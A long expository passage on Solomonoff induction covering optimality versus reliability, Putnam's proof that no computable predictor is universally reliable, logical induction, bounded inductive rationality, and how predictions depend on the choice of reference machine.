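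### Reliability and optimality

The convergence theorem establishes reliability, but only when the source is computable. The log-loss bound holds for any source, because its derivation doesn't assume that x came from μ. So μ can also be a rival's forecasting rule, and the Solomonoff predictor's loss on every sequence is then at most about K(μ) bits more than the rival's. Sterkenburg calls this property optimality.

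A sequence can have a 0 at every even position and, at the odd positions, digits that no program can generate. A simple computable rule predicts 0 at the even positions and gives each symbol probability 1/2 at the odd ones, so it loses 500,000 bits on the first million symbols. The Solomonoff predictor loses at most a constant more than that, even though the sequence has no computable source and the reliability theorem does not apply.

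Sterkenburg compares this with a proposal by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove in advance that induction will succeed, so he tried to show that it succeeds whenever success is possible. His rule, which projected the observed frequency of an event into the future, convinced few people. A mixture over all computable predictors looks more promising, because its guarantee covers every rival predictor that a person could program.

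Optimality limits total loss, however, and does not imply convergence. A rival that loses 1/n bits at step n becomes ever more accurate, but its total loss grows without limit, so staying within a constant of that total does not guarantee that the mixture's predictions converge. Sterkenburg adds that for any two Solomonoff predictors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. He also objects that the mixture over all computable predictors is incomputable, so it is not one of the methods among which it is supposed to be best.

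### Must nature be computable?

The statistician Mark Schervish raised the question of the source in a 1985 comment on *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (Dawid, 1985), a paper about how to draw probabilities from data. He observed that nature, as far as he knew, is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are" (quoted in Sterkenburg).

One reply is that nature is computable. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that, according to physics, precise rules govern the world, and that every physical system we know of is computable. Chernov and colleagues likewise write that computable probability distributions can model all physical theories. But the world may not be computable even if our theories of it are, and Sterkenburg finds it hard to evaluate the claim that we will only ever encounter computable sources.

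Rathmanner and Hutter have a better reply, which does not depend on physics. Consider a coin whose bias is a number that no program can calculate. Almost all numbers between 0 and 1 are like this, because there are only countably many programs. No member of M has exactly that bias, but Laplace's rule is a short program whose estimate still converges to it as the tosses accumulate. M loses at most a constant more than Laplace's rule, which loses about 10 bits more over a million tosses than someone who knows the bias. M's excess loss over that person is no longer bounded, but it grows only with the logarithm of the number of tosses.

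In general, if some computable predictor does well on an incomputable source, so does M. This reply gives up the claim that M is reliable and keeps only the claim that it is optimal. If every computable method failed on a sequence produced by nature, M would have no guarantee of success, but neither would any predictor that people could build.

### Late errors

The theorems bound the sum of the errors but not when they occur. When observations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, the error after n observations is typically around 1/√n. Chernov and colleagues explain that no useful estimate of this kind can be given for M at a particular step, because M is universal.

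In the table above, the loss falls to 0.005 bits by the tenth prediction, then jumps to 0.09 at the eleventh because program B predicts a one there. The full prior contains a program like B for every possible length of the run, and those whose switching point has a short description have the most weight. After n ones in a row, M assigns a 0 a probability of about 2^-K(n), up to a constant factor. M therefore assigns a higher probability to a break in the pattern after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093.

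Rathmanner and Hutter admit that this can seem absurd, but reply that both probabilities are negligible and that people seldom know exactly how many ravens they have seen, so averaging over the possible counts would smooth out the peaks. This makes the peaks harmless in ordinary cases, but it does not help an agent whose source does switch after a million steps. The program for such a source is short, so the total error stays small, but much of it occurs at the switch.

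### Complex sources

A bound of K(μ) bits is weak if K(μ) is enormous. Chernov and colleagues describe a source that repeatedly shows the same picture. Each picture counts as one symbol. The picture has 512 by 512 pixels in any of 16.8 million colours and no regularity that a program could exploit, so K(μ) is about 6.3 million bits. The standard bound therefore allows millions of errors, although anyone who had seen the picture a few times would expect it again.

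They therefore prove a bound on future errors. After a string x of l symbols, the expected total error from then on is at most

(K(μ|x) + K(l)) · ln 2

plus a constant, where K(μ|x) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ when it can also read x. One look at the picture supplies nearly all the information about the source, and the bound falls from millions to a constant. A further theorem replaces K(l) with a term that is small for typical data, which matters when l is a large number without a short description.

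But the new bound helps only when the past observations x are informative about μ. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that a source may produce a long, simple stretch and then a complicated one. In that case x contains little information about μ, and K(μ|x) is almost as large as K(μ). The predictor's user cannot tell from the bound which case applies, because calculating K(μ|x) would require knowing μ.

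The guarantee is also more fragile for more complex sources. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) study a predictor that approximates the ideal mixture, with an expected log loss within η bits of the mixture's on data drawn from the mixture itself. In the worst case, its total squared error on a source μ is of the order of K(μ) + η · 2^K(μ). To prove that errors this large occur, they take a string with very low probability under the mixture and replace the predictions that follow it with coin flips. If that probability is one in 2^20, η = 0.01 is enough to spoil more than 10,000 predictions in a row. On a source that always produces the string, the predictor makes all of these bad predictions. Averaged over sources in proportion to their prior weights, the extra error is only of the order of η, so large extra errors are confined to sources with low prior weight.

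### Why the no-free-lunch theorems do not apply

The no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning, which state that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible data sets, are compatible with Solomonoff's theorem. That average treats every sequence as equally probable, which is the same as assuming that a fair coin produces the data. No predictor can guess fair coin flips correctly more than half the time on average. If μ is the fair coin, M's probabilities converge to 1/2, which is the correct forecast but still leads to wrong guesses half the time.

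M does far better than a coin on structured sequences, which are few, and slightly worse on many others. M's probabilities for all strings of n bits add up to at most 1, so it can beat the coin by ten bits or more on at most one string in 1,024. On the others it gains less or loses, but by dominance it never loses more than the length of the coin program, which is 3 bits in the example. Rathmanner and Hutter describe this trade-off as Pareto optimality, meaning that any predictor that does better than M on one source must do worse on another.

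The dispute is therefore about which average matters. Rathmanner and Hutter call the even average absurd for the real world, because nobody who has seen only black ravens thinks the next one is as likely to be white as black. They assume that the world has some structure, without having to specify which. Sterkenburg draws the opposite lesson from the same mathematics, namely that every learning method needs restrictive assumptions, such as the convergence theorem's assumption that the source is computable.

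## Proofs that no computable predictor can match the ideal

Solomonoff's predictor has proven guarantees, but no computer can carry it out. No program can achieve the same guarantees by other means either, and the proof takes only a few lines. This section starts with the even shorter proof that Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable.

### Why no program can compute K

The phrase "the smallest whole number that nobody can describe in fewer than twenty words" has thirteen words, yet it seems to describe that number. In ordinary language, we can blame this paradox on the vagueness of "describe". If a description is a program, the word has an exact meaning, and the same reasoning can be turned into a proof that Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable.

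Suppose that some program computes K(x) for every string x. A second program could use it as a routine to go through all strings in order of length and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. Such a string exists, because there are infinitely many strings and only finitely many programs of up to a million bits. If the routine for K and the loop take 10,000 bits and the number one million takes 40, then a program of 10,040 bits prints a string that no program of up to a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the routine for K cannot exist. A longer routine would not help, because we could raise the threshold, and each doubling adds only a bit or two to the program.

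A computer can still approach K(x) from above by running all programs in rotation and recording the length of the shortest one so far that has printed x and halted. As with M, nobody can tell how close the current estimate is to the true value.

This does not settle the question about prediction. A forecaster needs good probabilities, not K itself, so some quite different program might be universally reliable. Ruling that out requires an argument that covers every program.

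### Putnam's argument

Carnap spent decades on an inductive logic in which logical rules assign a number to the support that evidence gives a hypothesis. In a paper he wrote in the 1950s and published in 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that Carnap should abandon the project. Sterkenburg's *Universal Prediction* (2018) reconstructs the dispute. Putnam placed two conditions on any adequate measure of support. First, if the data follow a computable pattern, the probability that the next observation fits the pattern must approach 1 as fitting observations accumulate. Second, the measure must be computable, at least in a weak sense. Putnam proved that no measure meets both conditions.

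Later authors usually simplify the proof by requiring full computability. Let p be any computable rule that gives probabilities for the next bit. We can build a sequence one bit at a time by calculating p's probabilities for 0 and 1 given the bits so far, then adding a bit whose probability is at most 1/2. There is always such a bit because the two probabilities add up to 1. The sequence is computable because p is, but p's probabilities never converge to the truth, and its log loss is at least one bit at every step.

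(Strictly, a program may know p's probabilities only to within some small error, and then it cannot always recognise an exact tie. If the error is at most 0.01, it can still pick a bit with a probability of at most 0.51, which is enough for the proof.)

The construction can be applied to Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next symbol after n symbols a probability of (ones + 1)/(n + 2) of being a 1. The rule is also one of Carnap's own measures, c*, which he obtained in 1950 by treating every possible count of ones as equally probable. With ties broken towards 1, the construction runs as follows.

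| Step | Sequence so far | Probability of a 1 | Bit added | Probability it had | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 10101 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 | 1.22 |

The sequence 101010… is easy to continue, but Laplace's rule never learns it because the rule counts the ones and ignores their order. Over the first million symbols it loses about 1,000,010 bits, slightly more than a predictor that assigns every symbol a probability of 1/2.

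Adding the pattern that Laplace's rule missed does not solve the problem. Take a predictor that gives half its weight to Laplace's rule and half to a program that prints 1010… forever. It assigns probability 3/4 to a 1 at the first step, so the construction starts with a 0. This eliminates the alternating program, and the full sequence is 01101010…, which alternates from its third symbol onwards. The new predictor never learns this sequence either. If we added this sequence too, the construction would produce another one that the predictor fails to learn.

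The ideal predictor does well on all these sequences. A program for the sequence that defeats p can consist of the program for p plus a short instruction to pick the less probable bit. If p takes 10,000 bits to write down, the sequence has a complexity of not much more than 10,000 bits. By the log-loss bound, the Solomonoff predictor then loses only about 10,000 bits on it in total, while p loses at least a million bits in a million steps.

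*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* uses the same construction to prove that M is not computable. If M were computable, we could build a computable sequence whose first t bits have probability at most 2^-t under M, which shrinks towards zero as t grows. But by dominance, the probability M assigns to the first t bits of any computable sequence must stay above some positive constant, however large t is.

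In an address for Radio Free Europe, also from 1963, Putnam concluded that there could be no "cleverest possible" learning machine. He contrasted Carnap's logic with a method that works from a list of hypotheses that people propose over time, and always predicts with the first one that the data have not refuted. If someone proposes the true hypothesis, and it is computable, the method eventually adopts it for good. Putnam thought this method was closer to science because it gives theories an indispensable role. But it avoids his proof only because its guarantee is limited to hypotheses that somebody proposes. If a program proposed the hypotheses, the program and the method together would form a computable predictor, and some computable sequence would defeat it.

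Carnap agreed that theories are indispensable, but replied that he had so far worked out his logic only for simple observation languages and that a richer language would need a new logic. He had written in 1950 that his measure was not computable in general, though he expected it to be computable in restricted classes of cases, so he had never fully accepted the condition Putnam held him to.

### Solomonoff and Levin's way out

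Computability theory has a standard way to avoid arguments of this type. Suppose that a computer could list all the programs that take a number and always return a number. Define a function whose value at i is one more than what the ith program returns for i. This function would be computable and would differ from every program on the list, so the list cannot be complete. If we also allow programs that run forever on some inputs, a computer can produce a complete list by listing all programs. The argument then fails because the ith program may run forever on input i, which leaves no value to add one to.

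Sterkenburg presents Solomonoff's and Levin's work as the same move applied to probabilities. The computable measures correspond to programs that always produce an output. Levin's wider class, the lower semicomputable semimeasures, corresponds to machines that may stop producing output. M belongs to this wider class and dominates every member of it, but it leaks probability because the class includes those machines.

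But the predictions are ratios of two values of M, and these ratios are not lower semicomputable. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* contains the first proof of this. It uses an infinite sequence in which every second bit repeats the bit before it, but M's probability for the repeated bit is infinitely often below some constant less than 1. If the ratios were lower semicomputable, we could build a lower semicomputable semimeasure that uses M's predictions at odd positions and assigns probability 1 to every repeat. M would have to dominate this semimeasure, but it cannot do so on this sequence because M's probabilities for the repeats multiply to zero.

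Sterkenburg found a shorter proof that stays closer to Putnam's. It again supposes that a program can approach the predictor's probabilities from below. A procedure can then estimate the probability of a further 1 after runs of ones of every length, until one of the estimates passes 1/2. This must happen eventually, because an endless run of ones is computable and the predictor is reliable on it. Since the estimates never exceed the true probability, the true probability is then also above 1/2. The procedure adds a 0 after that run, continues with ones until an estimate passes 1/2 again, adds another 0, and so on. The result is a computable sequence containing infinitely many zeros, each of which had a probability below 1/2. The predictor does not converge on this sequence, which contradicts its reliability.

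This procedure also produces 101010… when it is applied to Laplace's rule and the runs are searched in order. It requires only confirmation that the probability of another 1 has passed 1/2, as did Putnam's argument in 1963. His original condition was that one can compute how many more ones in a row would push that probability above 1/2.

The Solomonoff predictor is therefore only limit-computable, and widening the class of possible methods again, to include every limit-computable predictor, does not help. We can repeat Putnam's construction using an oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will halt. For each limit-computable predictor, this yields a limit-computable sequence that the predictor fails to learn. Sterkenburg notes that the two diagonal arguments recur at every higher level.

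Repairing the leak does not make the predictions any more computable. Those of Solomonoff's normalised version of M are still only limit-computable. The measure mixture, which discards programs that stop producing output, is worse. For some reference machines it is not even limit-computable, so an ordinary computer could not converge on its values however long it ran.

### When to stop the calculation

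A limit-computable quantity has an anytime algorithm, which gives a provisional answer whenever it is interrupted. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* argues that an ideal must at least be limit-computable, because a theory of learning is useless if ordinary machines cannot approximate it.

However, a forecaster needs a probability for the eleventh symbol before that symbol arrives. In the three-program example, an agent that had to bet just before the search reached program B would have bet at 0.998, with no sign that the figure was about to drop to 0.94.

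The agent therefore needs a rule for when to stop. It might stop after 2^n steps for the nth symbol, or once the estimate has moved by less than 0.001 over the last billion steps. Both rules are computable. But an approximation combined with a computable stopping rule is a computable predictor, so Putnam's construction produces a sequence on which it fails. If the decision to stop is instead incomputable, Sterkenburg argues, it was wrong to think of the ideal as within a computer's reach.

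How much this matters in practice depends on where the data come from. For each bit, the program that generates the bad sequence runs the agent's entire calculation and outputs the opposite of the agent's prediction, so it needs more computing time than the agent. An agent with a growing time budget can still learn every sequence whose program runs within that budget. The theorem is therefore no reason to expect failure on sources that are easy to simulate. It is more worrying when something in the agent's surroundings can predict the agent, as a rival in a game might.

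### Is the incomputability harmless?

Solomonoff thought that any method able to find every computable pattern must be incomputable, and Putnam's proof confirms this. Solomonoff concluded that anyone who insists on a computable method is choosing to miss some patterns. But a machine can run only computable methods, so it will miss some patterns whatever its designer prefers.

Solomonoff's phrase "gold standard" suggests a more modest defence, in which the ideal is a standard for judging other predictors. Sterkenburg compares this to ideal epistemology, which describes norms of perfect rationality that people can approach but never satisfy. Designers of predictors could likewise aim to get closer to the ideal as their computing resources grow.

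He objects that any computable method counts as an approximation of some Solomonoff predictor, and that the ideal gives no guidance about which approximation to use now. Universal reliability was a reason to use any Solomonoff predictor equally, but every approximation lacks it at every finite stage. The only advice left is to include as many hypotheses as possible, and he asks, "did we need all this math for that?" He would rather designers examine what their method assumes and whether those assumptions suit the data.

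The ideal is still of some use as a standard for comparing computable predictors. Suppose two predictors mix programs with the same weights, but one has a larger cap on running time and so includes everything in the other and more. The dominance argument shows that the total log loss of the predictor with the larger cap can exceed the other's by at most a fixed number of bits, while on some sequences it saves an unlimited number. Raising the cap is therefore safe in the long run. Whether it improves predictions on real data within a practical amount of computing time depends on how working approximations perform.

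Another defence is that Levin's construction is the best compromise between Putnam's two conditions. Sterkenburg replies that it satisfies neither, because the predictor is not computable and the class it is optimal for includes semimeasures that are hard to regard as methods anyone could use. If we give up on computability altogether, he sees little reason to prefer Levin's version to Solomonoff's simpler mixture of computable measures, whose probabilities always sum to one.

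### Logical induction

Another response is to look for a weaker guarantee that a program can satisfy. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) do this in *Logical Induction* for a reasoner who is uncertain about mathematics. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so the laws of probability require the reasoner to be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner who has not calculated the digit cannot comply, and a probability of about 10 per cent seems sensible.

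Logical induction treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day a slow process of deduction publishes more theorems, the reasoner posts a price for every sentence, and traders buy and sell at those prices. A computer must be able to generate each trader's strategy in polynomial time, meaning that the work on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if its potential losses stay within a fixed limit while its potential gains grow without limit. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day and, once the theorem was published, gain 50 cents on each. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no such trader can exploit.

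Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet this standard. The program works through a list of all the traders, gives them budgets, and merges them into a single firm, with less weight on traders further down the list. Each day it finds prices at which the firm can gain at most a tiny amount. Such prices exist because every trader's strategy must vary continuously with prices.

It follows that the prices converge and, in the limit, obey the laws of probability. If a fast program generates one theorem a day, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches one dollar, even if the proofs take ever longer to find. The reasoner therefore eventually assigns high probability to new theorems long before it finds their proofs. If the digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

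A logical inductor can also predict data if its language includes new symbols that appear in no axiom, each standing for one bit of a sequence. The limiting prices then strictly dominate M. This does not contradict Putnam's theorem, because the limiting prices are only limit-computable, while the prices on any given day are computable but do not dominate M. The logical induction criterion does not constrain any single day, so a logical inductor would still satisfy it if every price on the 23rd day were set to zero.

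The stopping problem also prevents any program from calculating how long to wait for the price of a provable sentence to approach a dollar. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any level below a dollar, a day after which the sentence's price would stay above that level if the sentence were provable. One could then decide whether a sentence is provable by checking whether its price stays above each level after the calculated day, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below a dollar. But no program can decide provability for a theory rich enough to describe computations.

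A counterpart to Putnam's construction is a sentence that is true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could react to the exact price, they would buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any price from 50 cents up, so no price would balance their orders. But their orders must vary continuously with the price, so there is a price at which they neither buy nor sell. A reasoner who prices such sentences at about 50 cents loses about a bit on each one, as on Putnam's sequence, but no efficient trader can profit from it. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", since it wastes resources and has poor bounds on how fast it converges.

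### Bounded inductive rationality

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) sets a computable standard for choices. In each of a series of decisions, an agent picks an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The agent has a list of hypotheses, programs that each output a recommended option and a promised reward.

The standard requires that, in the long run, the agent's estimates not exceed its actual rewards on average. It also requires that if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent's own estimate, the agent keep testing it by taking the actions it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total reward from these tests falls further and further below the total predicted.

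Suppose that in round t one option pays the binary digit of π at position 2^t and the other pays a known amount x, and that the agent cannot predict these digits better than chance. One hypothesis recommends the digit and estimates its reward at slightly less than 1/2, and the digit pays at least that much on average. Another recommends x and estimates its reward at x, which is always correct. The agent cannot reject either hypothesis forever, so its own estimates must rise to about the larger of 1/2 and x. It also must not overestimate, so it has to earn about that much, which requires taking the digit when x is below 1/2 and x when x is above 1/2, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

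An auction can produce such an agent. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its current wealth. The highest bidder makes the decision, pays its bid and collects the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of wealth, but a small regular allowance lets them bid again.

Oesterheld and colleagues also calculate how much computation this requires. If the hypotheses are the programs that need at most on the order of g(t) steps in round t, the agent needs g(t) multiplied by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. Except in trivial cases, it cannot manage within the order of g(t) itself. As in Putnam's argument, an agent that takes proper account of every program in a class has to lie outside that class. The agent must therefore be incomputable if the class contains all computable predictors, but if the class has a time limit, the agent need only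 be slightly slower than the programs it evaluates.

The guarantee is that if an efficient program can identify an option in every round that is sure to give at least a certain reward, the agent's average reward will in the long run be at least the average of those minimums. This holds even when the environment predicts the agent. Suppose that one option gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. Whichever option the agent takes, the other would have given more, so no agent can meet a standard that requires the better option every time. An agent that meets the weaker standard learns to take the first option in nearly every round. However, it ignores how its choices affect rewards in later rounds.

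## How much depends on the choice of reference machine

The bounds on the Solomonoff predictor's errors contain K(μ), which depends on the reference machine. Advocates answer that switching between any two suitable machines changes K(μ) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on μ. This is a theorem with a short proof, and because of it most papers don't name a machine. But the choice of machine can still matter a lot if the constant is large.

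### The invariance theorem

Take two universal machines, U and V. Because U is universal, some code t makes it behave as V: given t followed by any program p, U prints whatever V prints when given p. Now let p be V's shortest program for a string x. Then t followed by p is a program for x on U, with length |t| + K_V(x), and U's shortest program for x cannot be longer than that:

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |t|

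Swapping the machines gives the same inequality in the other direction, with a second translator t′. The two complexities therefore differ by at most the length of the longer translator, which does not depend on x. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin obtained this result independently. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Solomonoff's proof was informal.

Bédard uses the programming languages Lisp and Python as an example. A single constant bounds the difference between a string's complexities in the two languages, however long the string. The theorem holds for machines that accept another machine's programs unaltered after a fixed prefix, but the ability to simulate other machines is not enough for the proof. Bédard describes a universal machine that accepts programs only in unary notation, so program number q becomes a row of q ones. A 20-bit program could then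 take about a million bits, and no constant makes up for such growth.

A similar inequality holds for the Solomonoff prior. A random input to U begins with t with probability 2^-|t|, and from then on U behaves as V does on random input, so

M_U(x) ≥ 2^-|t| · M_V(x)

Predicting with M_U therefore loses at most |t| bits more on any sequence than predicting with M_V. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) similarly shows that, on computable sequences, changing the machine changes the bound on wrong guesses only by a constant. It also shows that agents that act have no such guarantee.

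### How large the constant can be

A translator of 10,000 bits changes the complexity of a billion-bit file by at most 0.001 per cent of the file's length, which hardly matters. For a string of ten bits, however, a constant of 10,000 puts no useful limit on how much the complexity can change. Kolmogorov saw the problem in 1965 and supposed that "reasonable" machines would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Yet even a difference of 100 bits would allow two priors to give the same string probabilities that differ by a factor of about 10^30.

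The theorem applies even to contrived machines. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) explains how to build, for any string s, a machine on which s has low complexity. In a simple version, the new machine reads one bit. If the bit is 0, it prints s and halts, and if the bit is 1, it passes the rest of the input to U. If s is a million random bits, its complexity is about a million on U and exactly 1 on the new machine. The theorem still holds, because a translator that lets U imitate the new machine has to contain s.

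The order in which we choose the machines and the sequence therefore matters. Sterkenburg points out that if we fix two machines and then let a sequence grow, the two complexities per symbol converge, but if we fix the sequence first and then choose the machines, the difference can be "literally anything". An agent is in the second situation because it has a finite record and must still justify its choice of machine. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) adds that the theorem doesn't give the rate at which the values from different machines converge.

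Predictions can vary just as freely. Leike and Hutter prove that mixing a universal mixture M with any lower semicomputable semimeasure ρ in fixed proportions gives another universal mixture, as long as M has positive weight. By Wood and colleagues' equivalence, the result is also the Solomonoff prior of some machine. For example, if ρ assigns probability 1 to the sequence of ten zeros followed by only ones, then 0.999ρ + 0.001M is a Solomonoff prior. After ten zeros, it assigns a probability of at least 0.999 to the next bit being a one. The same construction works for any finite record and either continuation.

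### The ten zeros on another machine

In the three-program example, program A (all zeros) had 5 bits and program B (ten zeros, then ones) had 9. Suppose another machine swaps these lengths and leaves the fair coin at 3 bits. After ten zeros, in units of 2^-13, A has a weight of 16, B has 256 and the coin has 1. The probability of another zero is then 16.5/273, or 0.06, compared with 0.94 on the first machine. Two agents with the same data and the same rule would therefore each be 94% confident, one that the next bit is a zero and the other that it is a one, because they use different reference machines.

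Whether "all zeros" is a simpler program than "ten zeros, then ones" depends on what the language provides as basic instructions. Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* gives a version of each program in Python. An endless loop that prints 0 takes two lines. Printing ten zeros and then ones takes six, because the program needs a counter and a second loop. In a language that cannot print a 0 or a 1 directly, one instruction might print 0 in the first ten positions of the output and 1 in all later positions, and another might do the reverse. Ten zeros followed by ones would then take two lines, and "all zeros" would need a counter to switch instructions after the tenth position. The counter corresponds to the date that Goodman's speaker of the grue language needs to define "green".

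If the eleventh symbol is a zero, it eliminates B, and the second machine's probability for a twelfth zero rises to 0.98. With only three programs, the disagreement ends after one surprise. But a language that makes "ten zeros, then ones" short may also make similar programs short. Suppose "eleven zeros, then ones" takes 6 bits, "twelve zeros, then ones" takes 7, and "thirteen zeros, then ones" takes 8, while A still takes 9.

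| Zeros seen | Probability of another zero | Loss if a zero comes (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | 1.05 |
| 11 | 0.47 | 1.10 |
| 12 | 0.43 | 1.22 |
| 13 | 0.33 | 1.58 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.003 |

The first figure is higher than 0.06 because the three new programs also predict a zero at the eleventh place. A forecaster who always bets on the more probable symbol is still wrong four times in a row, because another program takes the place of each one eliminated.

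The forecaster cannot keep guessing wrong forever. Program A is 9 bits long, so the total log loss on an endless run of zeros is at most 9 bits. Each wrong guess adds at least one bit, so the forecaster can make at most nine wrong guesses on this sequence, however the machine arranges its other programs. On a machine where "all zeros" takes 1,000 bits, the limit is 1,000. A bad choice of machine therefore causes only finitely many wrong guesses on this sequence, but no single limit holds for all machines.

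### Agreement in the limit

Every Solomonoff predictor's probabilities converge to the true ones with probability 1 when the data come from a computable source, so any two such predictors also converge to each other. Neth calls this the convergence reply and states it for predictions about the whole future, using the terms absolute continuity and total variation distance. A prior p is absolutely continuous with respect to p′ if every event with positive probability under p also has positive probability under p′. The total variation distance between two priors is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event.

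David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the relevant theorem in 1962. If p is absolutely continuous with respect to p′, and both learn the first n symbols of the same sequence, then the distance between them tends to zero as n grows. This happens with probability 1 according to p. Dominance supplies the condition, because each Solomonoff prior gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other gives it. (Neth sets aside the leak in these priors and treats them as ordinary probability measures.)

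We can also limit how long the disagreement lasts. If two predictors give the next zero probabilities a and b, and the true value is m, then (a − b)² is at most 2(a − m)² + 2(b − m)². Combined with Solomonoff's theorem of 1978, this bounds the expected total of the squared differences between them by

(K_U(μ) + K_V(μ)) · ln 2

up to a constant. If the source takes 100 bits on one machine and 300 on the other, the total is at most about 277. That is finite, but it would let the two predictors differ by 0.1 for more than 27,000 steps.

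Neth grants for the sake of argument that such convergence gives the theory a desirable kind of objectivity, but convergence does not help someone who has seen finitely many green emeralds and wants to know the color of the next one. Leike and Hutter similarly point out that if a forecaster will make only m predictions and the machine's shortest program for the sequence is longer than m bits, the error bound allows every prediction to be wrong.

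A more cautious policy is to accept only predictions that hold for every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) adopts this policy, following the practice in algorithmic information theory of proving only theorems that are true for every such machine. The policy works for statements about the limit, but it can never yield a forecast of the next symbol, because after any finite record each of the two possible continuations is almost certain on some machine.

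### Neth's dilemma

An agent can run only a computable approximation to a Solomonoff prior. Neth leaves the method of approximation unspecified but requires the result to be a computable probability measure. An agent with incoherent probabilities will accept a series of bets that is sure to lose money, and nobody could use a measure that isn't computable. By Putnam's argument, every computable probability measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence.

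Two approximations, p and p′, may assign probability zero to different sequences. If p′ assigns positive probability to a sequence that p rules out, then p′ is not absolutely continuous with respect to p, and Blackwell and Dubins's theorem no longer guarantees agreement. Neth also cites a 2018 result by Nielsen and Stewart, which implies that p′ must then assign positive probability to polarisation, where the total variation distance between the two tends to 1 as both are updated on the same data.

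The toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose two designers, one with each machine, limit their search to programs of at most 8 bits. The limit excludes B on the first machine and A on the second, but keeps the coin on both. After ten zeros, the first predictor gives another zero a probability of 0.998, and the second gives it 0.002. An eleventh zero rules out B, which leaves the second predictor with only the coin. If the zeros continue, it will give the next zero a probability of 1/2 forever, while the first predictor approaches certainty. Without the limit on length, the two machines' predictions would have converged.

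The convergence reply therefore works only for priors that nobody can compute, so an advocate cannot combine it with the reply that approximations are good enough. Agreeing on one machine would not remove the problem, because two designers can still approximate the same prior differently, for example by setting different limits on program length or running time.

Neth considers a repair: accept only approximations that agree on which events have probability zero. These would converge, but they would all rule out at least one computable sequence in advance. That assumes more than computability, and Solomonoff's prior was meant to avoid such assumptions. Alternatively, one could say that the agent's real prior is the incomputable one and that approximations are only tools for reporting it. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have such a prior, since whatever the agent represents and acts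 on seems to be computable.

The argument shows that agreement is not guaranteed, but not how often approximations disagree in practice. Two predictors that mix the same programs with different weights dominate each other, so they converge. Designers who agree on a list of programs can therefore ignore the weights in the long run, but they still need a reason for choosing that list.

### Why every predictor counts as an approximation

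Sterkenburg's objection that any computable predictor approximates some Solomonoff predictor rests on building a machine like the following one for Laplace's rule of succession. The machine first reads one bit. If the bit is 0, it uses the remaining input as coin tosses to generate a sequence with Laplace's probabilities. If the bit is 1, it behaves like the universal machine U, except that it idles for a billion steps before printing each symbol. This machine is universal because it can still run every program that U can.

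If we allow a million steps per symbol, only Laplace's rule produces any output within that cap, so the approximation is identical to Laplace's rule. As the cap rises without limit, the approximation approaches the machine's full Solomonoff prior. We could replace Laplace's rule with any other computable predictor, including one that always expects the opposite of what has happened so far.

So saying that a system "approximates Solomonoff induction" rules nothing out if the speaker can choose the machine and the cap afterwards. Sterkenburg compares this to the complaint that Bayesianism is empty because one can reconstruct any conclusion as the result of some Bayesian inference.

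Appeals to simplicity have the same weakness. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, concede that any prior ν can count as a preference for simplicity, because one can design a code that describes each string x in about log2(1/ν(x)) bits. The most probable strings then have the shortest descriptions.

The statement has content if someone names the machine and the cap beforehand, because a system's predictions can then differ from those of the named approximation. But the statement is then about one particular prior, and that prior needs its own defence.

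### The search for a natural machine

If one machine were the natural choice, the constant would have a definite value and the dispute would matter much less. Rathmanner and Hutter observe that two machines that always give the same output for the same input assign the same complexities, however they are built. Choosing a universal machine therefore amounts to choosing how to encode the machines it simulates. They find it easier to argue that an encoding is natural than that a machine is. But this doesn't settle which choice is natural, because the grue language is also an encoding, and its native speakers would find it natural.

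Another idea is to choose the smallest universal machine, which would at least exclude one with a million random bits built in. But size depends on what we count, such as the states of a Turing machine or the symbols in a formula, and different counts can make different machines the smallest. A commenter on the forum post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* suspected that Turing machines favour discrete theories over theories with continuous fields, such as Maxwell's equations, and that every language has some similar bias. Excluding large machines also doesn't settle the example, where a change of four bits in each program was enough to reverse the prediction.

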